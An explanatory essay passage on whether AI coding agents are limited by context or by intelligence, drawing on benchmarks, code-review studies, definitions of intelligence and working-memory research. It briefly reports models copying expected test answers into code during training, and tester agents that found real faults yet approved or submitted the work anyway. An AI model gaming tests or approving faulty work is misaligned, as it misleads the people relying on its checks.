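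*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback on a benchmark of 50 web projects. When an agent's first attempt failed, the control group received the error messages from the tests. The other group also received measurements from scripts that opened the page, clicked on it, and inspected the files and server. A script might report that a layout setting was `wrap` when the test expected `wrap-reverse`. With MiniMax M2.7 writing the code, the second attempt succeeded in 57.6% of cases with these measurements and 45.1% without them.

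That difference could be due to chance, since the higher figure comes from only 66 retried tasks. The benchmark is also noisy because an agent that fails a task twice forfeits the rest of the project. On projects that combine a web page with a server, the success rate fell from 38% to 17% between the two runs, even though neither run used the extra measurements.

A stronger coding model, GLM-5, did worse with the extra feedback. It solved 44.5% of all tasks within two attempts with only the test errors, and 37.7% when it also had measurements from scripts written by GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues think a strong model can correct itself from the test errors, so additional diagnosis mostly adds noise. But 3 points of the 6.8-point drop came from first attempts, before the agent had received any diagnosis of that task, so part of the drop may be chance.

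In both groups, an agent made a second attempt only if its title form had failed a browser test, so it already had evidence that something was wrong. The experiment therefore measures how much a better diagnosis helps once a fault has been detected, but not the benefit of detecting it.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing discovery in *Coding with Eyes*. They asked models to build desktop applications from screenshots and written instructions, then let an agent operate each application and look for faults. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 21.7% to 28.3%, while methods that relied on text feedback gained about 3 points, roughly half as much. But the net gain equals only about one in twelve of the original failures, and most applications still failed after the agent tried to repair them.

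Fixes can also cause new problems. In *WebGen-Agent* (2025), letting an agent test a website's functions slightly lowered the score for its appearance, probably because some of the fixes spoiled the layout.

### What a lack of feedback means

Douglas thinks models do well when they have a good signal of success and struggle when they don't, which could apply to their training or to their work. On training, Douglas told Patel that software suits reinforcement learning because a program either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. Even this signal has gaps, since models sometimes find the expected answers and copy them into the code. It is much harder to automatically score whether a page looks right or is pleasant to use. This may be one reason computer use had fallen a little short of Douglas's expectations by 2025.

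The feedback an agent gets while working is information that enters its context. In the title example, the failure looks like missing context because the agent doesn't know that the old title comes back. This fact didn't exist until the program ran, so nobody could have put it in the prompt. To get it, the agent needs the skill to operate a browser, and the judgement to think of reloading the page and to treat what it sees as a fault.

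Judgement looks like the hardest of these obstacles to overcome. Anthropic's engineer wrote that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent", meaning a poor tester. In early runs, it had the context and skill to find real faults, but then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. It judged reasonably well only after the engineer had revised its instructions several times. Similarly, the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

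A better model sometimes needs less feedback. It might notice the mismatch between `title` and `headline` while reading the two files, without opening a browser. When Anthropic's engineer switched to Claude Opus 4.6, the separate tester became unnecessary for work the new model did reliably on its own, but it remained useful on harder projects. In a music program, the tester found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. It was less helpful with the music itself because Claude can't hear.

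### Human review

Even when an agent has tested its work, a person usually has to decide whether to accept it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

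| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. People coped mainly by approving more changes without comment and leaving other changes to AI reviewers. The company accepted less human review, so human review didn't stop it from reaching its target.

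The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also attribute only part of the doubling to AI, with a main estimate of a 1.46-fold increase.

Their results also offer some support for the context claim. Using AI raised developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Older code usually has more history that an agent doesn't know. At this company it also used older technology, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

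AI-written changes may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It estimates that AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but total usage did not rise.

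Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, while at a high value one could easily replace the other. A value of 0.25 means that faster coding adds little unless people can also do more of the remaining work. That work includes reviewing code, deciding what to build and judging when it is ready. Faster coding also doesn't create demand for another app.

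## Whether context is part of intelligence

When the agent in the Kubernetes test corrected one sorting routine and missed a second, it lacked both a fact and the inference that would have led to it. So many failures are like this that some people think the whole dispute rests on a false contrast. Their objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do well across many different tasks.
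2. Doing well across many tasks requires holding, selecting and acquiring relevant information.
3. In people, these abilities go closely with reasoning.
4. So "limited by context, not by intelligence" sets intelligence against one of its own parts.

If this is correct, the context claim is a roundabout way of saying that models need to be more intelligent. A defender of the claim could replace "intelligence" with "reasoning", since reasoning is only one part of intelligence. The premise about people is meant to answer this reply, because the narrower wording also fails if handling information and reasoning are almost the same ability.

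### Definitions of intelligence

The objection starts from a close-to-standard definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed this definition from about 70 others in 2007. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that performance alone is a poor measure, because developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, and the system may still be unable to handle anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

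By Chollet's definition, if two agents start with the same knowledge, the more intelligent one gains more skill from the same experience. For example, two such agents might each fix ten bugs in an unfamiliar program. If the first can then fix six of the next ten bugs and the second only three, the first is more intelligent. A manual that raises the second agent's score to six makes it more skilled but no more intelligent, so the definition doesn't count supplied facts as part of intelligence. Chollet explicitly includes memory, and a system that forgets its experience can hardly turn it into skill.

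His formal version is harder to apply to a coding agent. It distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. For example, a procedure that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a trained network that plays one game is a skill program. A language model with fixed weights resembles the trained network. On that reading, the intelligence belongs to the training process, and the agent's context is only the skill program's working storage. But an agent that reads a test result and changes its approach is also learning, and all of that learning happens in its context. On this second reading, handling context well is most of what makes an agent intelligent.

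Chollet wants a useful definition of intelligence and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as a sign of intelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper bases its measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities using more than a century of statistics on cognitive tests. It selects ten broad abilities, adapts tests of them for AI, and gives each ability 10 points.

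| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 falls 43 points short of the full score. The three memory abilities account for 22 of the missing points and on-the-spot reasoning for only 3. Someone who thinks memory, rather than reasoning, holds models back could cite this table, but so could someone who makes the objection, because Hendrycks and colleagues count those 22 points as missing intelligence.

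For programming, the component scores matter more than the totals. Both models got full marks on the text part of the working-memory score, and GPT-5 lost its six points on images, sound and combinations of the two. Its zero for long-term storage is a more serious gap for a coding agent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this gap to amnesia, because the model has to learn the context again in every interaction. They deliberately left out specialised job skills, so the total doesn't predict how well a model writes software.

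Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and retrieval as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Loading an entire codebase into the window uses the model's working memory in place of long-term memory. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Retrieval makes up for the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training, but it also hides the lack of a memory that grows with experience. To supply that memory, they suggest something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

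The paper is now a year old and covers no current models. But Codex still uses notes and searches of earlier text to give GPT-6 Astra continuity, and Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably call these workarounds too.

Adding up ten scores also assumes that a strength can compensate for a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts this and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore also reports the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 50 and a geometric mean of 30. Scores of 100 and 0 also have an ordinary mean of 50, but their geometric mean is 0. On the four parts of working memory, GPT-5's scores of 100, 0, 25 and 50 percent have an ordinary mean of 43.8 and a geometric mean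 of only 1.9. (It isn't exactly zero, apparently because the calculation replaces the zero with a very small number.)

A strict geometric mean would give a system with no long-term storage a general intelligence score of zero, however well it reasons. That would settle the dispute in favour of the objection, but only because of the formula chosen. The same formula would also give zero to an otherwise normal person with amnesia.

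Under any of these definitions, a system needs relevant information to do well, but that doesn't necessarily make the information part of its intelligence. A chess player needs enough light to see the board, and nobody counts the light as intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the quality of a system's sensors for a similar reason. Information is more like the light, though the ability to select or acquire it is plausibly part of intelligence.

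### Working memory and reasoning in people

In a typical test of working memory, a person sees the letters H, N and C and is then told to add 4. The answer is L, R, G, with each letter moved forward four places. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* explains that moving each letter is easy. The hard part is remembering the first result while working out the second, and both while working out the third.

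Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, gave several tests of this kind and standard reasoning tests to four groups of 412 to 723 people. They estimated what the memory tests had in common and what the reasoning tests had in common. These two underlying factors had correlations between .80 and .90, which means they shared 64% to 81% of their variation (the square of the correlation).

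Even so, Kyllonen and Christal could distinguish reasoning from working memory. Reasoning correlated more strongly with general knowledge, and working memory with processing speed.

*Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005), a later meta-analysis of 86 samples, found a much weaker link. The average correlation between working memory and general intelligence was .479, which corresponds to 23% of the variation. Two groups of psychologists published replies. One, led by Klaus Oberauer, argued that errors in method had made the estimate too low, and found a very high correlation when it reanalysed the same data. Beier then answered both groups for the original team in *Working Memory and Intelligence Different Constructs*.

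Part of the disagreement is about what to correlate. Any single test measures some skill of its own as well as the general ability. A memory test that uses sums, for instance, also rewards people who are quick at arithmetic. If half of the variation in each of two tests reflects the general abilities, and those abilities correlate at .85, the tests themselves will correlate at only about .43:

.85 × √(0.5 × 0.5) ≈ .43

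Ackerman and colleagues corrected for random error in the tests, but that correction doesn't remove the effect of skills specific to one kind of test. The average correlation between pairs of tests can therefore be near .48 even when the underlying factors are much more strongly correlated.

Even the higher figures can't establish that working memory is part of reasoning or identical to it. People with long arms tend to have long legs, but an arm isn't part of a leg, and lengthening one doesn't lengthen the other. Oberauer's group regarded working memory as a strong predictor of reasoning that helps to explain it, not as the same thing.

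A researcher has to change one ability to find out whether it affects another. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports an experiment in which 60 people solved a test of abstract patterns while doing a second task. When the second task occupied the part of working memory that controls attention, scores on the test fell, and this interference accounted for 15% of the variation in scores. People evidently use working memory to reason, but the paper's title expresses the view that much else is involved. Du and colleagues found a similar effect in language models with long prompts.

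Training studies try to improve working memory instead of burdening it. A meta-analysis of 87 publications, which the same paper summarises, found that training raised performance by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks, about 0.3 on other tests of working memory, and less than 0.1 on average on tests of ability such as reading comprehension and arithmetic. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a gain of 0.10 standard deviations in adults' nonverbal ability, or about 1.5 points on an IQ scale. Even that figure is doubtful, because the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group, and in four of those five the control group got worse for no clear reason.

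These results are weaker evidence against a causal link than they first appear. The training usually lasted only 10 to 12 hours, and the gain of 0.3 on other memory tests suggests that it barely raised working memory in general. If the correlation between working memory and reasoning came entirely from working memory driving reasoning, that gain should have raised reasoning by about 0.26 with a correlation of .85, or 0.14 with a correlation of .479. The observed gain of 0.1 or less counts against the higher estimate but isn't far from the lower one. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* reports that trainees improved in working memory but not in solving analogies. It notes that when training fails to improve reasoning, the training may have failed, the link may be weak, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong reasoning test.

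Psychologists also disagree about what makes working memory useful. *Working memory, short-term memory, and general fluid intelligence* reports that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, was strongly related to working memory but not to short-term memory, which is simple storage. The paper proposes that the important ability is keeping something in mind despite interference and distraction. Oberauer, Süß and colleagues (2008), in *Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence*, stress the ability to build relations between items. On both accounts, the number of items a person can store matters less than what the person can do with them.

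One popular argument for the same conclusion doesn't work. Researchers had found that a memory test predicted success on easy and hard reasoning problems about equally well, and inferred that storage space couldn't explain the link, because hard problems should need more of it. *Item Difficulty of Intelligence Test Items* (Frischkorn and Oberauer, 2020) showed that almost any pattern across easy and hard problems can arise whatever the cause of the link, so the pattern can't show whether storage space explains it.

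The premise about people is therefore partly true. Working memory and reasoning are closely correlated, and reasoning partly depends on working memory. But a correlation across people doesn't carry over to machines. People all have brains built on the same plan, and good health or schooling may improve several abilities at once. In models, these abilities can develop separately. In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while working memory for text stayed the same. This comparison is rough because both models got the maximum score on the text test, which could hide an improvement.

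### H.M., Otto and a new engineer

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, known in research as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison still had a normal IQ and could hold a conversation, but he formed no new lasting memories of facts or events. Researchers who had worked with him for years had to introduce themselves again at each meeting. He could still learn some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having tried it before.

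The case of H.M. shows that even a person can lose the ability to form lasting memories and still reason well. An IQ test puts everything the person needs on the page, so this loss has little effect on the score. Outside the test, H.M. needed other people's care. He had lost no intelligence as measured by IQ, but he had lost a great deal under the objection's definition, the ability to do well across many tasks. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, he would lose at least the 10 points for memory storage.

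If H.M. had been a programmer, he might have managed a bug like `kernS`, which an engineer can fix in one short sitting, but not a project that lasted months. A coding agent with no notes is in a similar position. But an agent can read a hundred pages of notes before each session and use all of them, while H.M. would have forgotten the first pages by the time he reached the last.

In *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers use a well-known thought experiment to consider whether such notes count as memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about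 it. The notebook does the job of memory, so they count it as part of his mind. Their argument relies on the fact that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts its contents without checking, and wrote down only what he had accepted as true.

A context file meets some of these conditions. It is always there when a session starts, and agents trust it, even too readily, as Xu and Wu found with outdated files. A document the agent has to search for is less like Otto's notebook, because the agent may never look for it. A file someone else wrote also fails the last condition, since the agent never accepted its contents in the first place.

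If the file is part of the agent's mind, "limited by context" means limited by its own memory, which seems to help the objection. But Clark and Chalmers were arguing about beliefs. A person who adds an address to Otto's notebook gives him a new belief without making him cleverer. In the same way, a line about a bank's retry limit makes an agent better informed but not more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree with Clark and Chalmers about the notebook itself, treating it as a workaround for Otto's lost memory.

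The third case is an able engineer who has been at a company for a year. She can fix in ten minutes what would have taken her two hours on her first day, though her IQ is about the same. Few people would say that she has become far more intelligent, or that she would lose most of the gain by changing jobs, but both would follow if intelligence were simply the ability to do well at tasks. People readily understand the claim that context, rather than intelligence, limited her on her first day.

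The comparison with a new engineer made Aschenbrenner's version of the claim persuasive. It holds for the facts she lacked, but less well for how she learned them. She gathered this context herself over a year by noticing what puzzled her, working out whom to ask, remembering the answers, and judging which old documents to ignore. A less able colleague would have learned less in the same time. By Chollet's definition, that difference is a difference in intelligence. A model that needs someone else to supply all its context resembles the engineer on her first day, but it hasn't shown that it could learn the job as she did.

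### Four senses of "context"

The objection and the context claim can both seem right because people use the word "context" for four different things: the size of the context window, the facts an agent has, its skill at selecting and using what is in the window, and its skill at finding what is missing.

The objection doesn't apply to the size of the context window. The window is storage, and in people simple storage is not strongly related to fluid intelligence. If window size alone determined intelligence, a model that accepts a million tokens would be far more intelligent than any person, since people can keep only a few unrelated items in mind. A very small window would still limit an intelligent model, just as a person who can't write anything down will struggle with long division.

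Intelligence also doesn't include the facts an agent has. The examples of the engineer and Otto's new address support this, as does Chollet's separation of skill from intelligence. Experiments that withheld facts from models support it too, because stronger models did no better than weaker ones when the missing fact was an arbitrary number. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the boundary less sharply, because they include general knowledge as one of their ten abilities. But general knowledge means what most educated people know, which doesn't include the reason for one company's payment delay.

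On every account here, skill in selecting and using information already in the context is part of intelligence. This skill is very close to what psychologists call working memory, the ability to keep hold of the right item despite distraction. An agent uses it when it ignores an old version of a function next to the new one, or connects a rule at the top of a file with a line at the bottom. So a defender of the context claim who says that models "lose track" of a long context is describing a limit on intelligence, even though the problem appears only in long contexts.

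The objection also covers most of the skill of finding missing information, though the evidence is different. The correlations in people are almost no evidence about this skill, because the tests supply all the information. The closest item in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery is a card-sorting test that requires discovering an unstated rule from feedback. It is worth 1 point of 100, and GPT-5 got 0. But the definitions that refer to wide-ranging tasks clearly require this skill, since most tasks outside an examination don't come with everything needed to solve them. An engineer who guesses that a strange delay must have a reason is reasoning about what she doesn't know. Only the last step, learning the reason, lies outside her intelligence, because being cleverer won't recover it if nobody wrote it down and the one person who knew it has left.

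| Sense of "context" | Part of intelligence? | Remedy | What a forecast depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the window | No | More memory, cheaper attention | Hardware costs and model design |
| Facts possessed | No | Write facts down and give the agent access | How well companies keep and share records |
| Using what is in view | Yes | Better training, shorter and cleaner prompts | Progress from one model to the next |
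| Finding what is missing | Mostly | Better training, search tools, people to ask | Progress in models, and the access people grant |

### Why the distinction still matters

People who make the context claim can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that one part can limit the whole. A mechanic who says a car is held back by its tyres and not its engine is telling the owner what to buy, even though the tyres are part of the car. Similarly, a person can agree that memory is part of intelligence and still want to know whether memory or reasoning is holding an agent back.

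A team's coding agent shortened the delay before retrying a payment. If only the colleague who took the bank's phone call knows the reason for the delay, a better model may at most stop and ask, while one line in the project's notes would solve the problem for every model. If that line was already in the agent's context and the agent ignored it, more notes won't help, and the team needs a better model or a shorter prompt. Calling both failures "a lack of intelligence" would obscure this difference, which determines how the team should spend its money.

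The forecasts also differ. GPT-6 Astra's context window is about the size of the one Gemini 1.5 Pro had in early 2024, so judging by window size alone, models would seem to have hardly improved at coding since then. Whether people write facts down depends on their habits, which needn't change when a new model comes out. A company could therefore find that each new model fixes bugs better but is just as likely to upset the bank.

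But this reply supports a more modest claim than the one many developers make. "Context, not intelligence" is a valid contrast when "context" means the size of the window or the facts the agent has, because neither is part of intelligence. The other two senses are part of intelligence, so an agent that needs to handle context better needs to be more intelligent in a particular way.

### The doubt about latent intelligence

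The claim that models are "already clever enough" also implies that the intelligence is present in the model and that better memory and tools will release it. Aschenbrenner calls this "unhobbling", by analogy with a horse that could run if its legs were untied. Sceptics doubt that there is much to release. They think a model that can't keep track of a long job lacks the ability to do long jobs, and that whatever fixes this adds a new ability. One reviewer of Aschenbrenner's essays was undecided. He thought a chatbot showed some hidden ability when it did better after a user offered to tip it, but he could not say how much.

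The two views lead to different predictions if "latent" is defined strictly. An ability is latent if it can be brought out without further training or information about the task. Offering the model a monetary tip meets this test, and so does the change of harness that raised Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. The new harness supplied no facts about any of the games, so the ability to solve them must already have been in the model. Li and colleagues' agents also did better after writing their own summary of a repository, without receiving any new facts.

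Other improvements fail the test. Qwen3-8B needed further training before it could make good use of a harness for long texts, so the better harness was not enough by itself. An optimist could argue that the training, 1,000 examples on unrelated subjects, can't have taught the model much and must have drawn on an ability it nearly had. Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 also came from a new model, so harness changes can't explain it.

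Many cases fall in between because the person who builds the harness contributes some of the thinking. Anthropic's testing agent found real faults and dismissed them until an engineer had rewritten its instructions several times. Those instructions contained the engineer's judgement about which faults matter, but no facts about the next program. Similarly, a designer who builds a harness to make an agent plan, write tests and review its own work in a fresh context has already decided how a good programmer should proceed. Chollet's warning about skill that developers "buy" applies here. The agent's performance is real, and a user may not care where it comes from, but it is poor evidence that the model already had the intelligence.

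If the sceptics count every aid as added intelligence, they should say the same about people, who also work better with notes, checklists and colleagues. But an engineer who forgets a step without her checklist doesn't become more intelligent when she picks it up. A better measure is how well she works when she has to write the checklist herself, and agents can be tested the same way. Li and colleagues' agents passed a simple version of this test by writing useful summaries, although the harness had to prompt them to do so.
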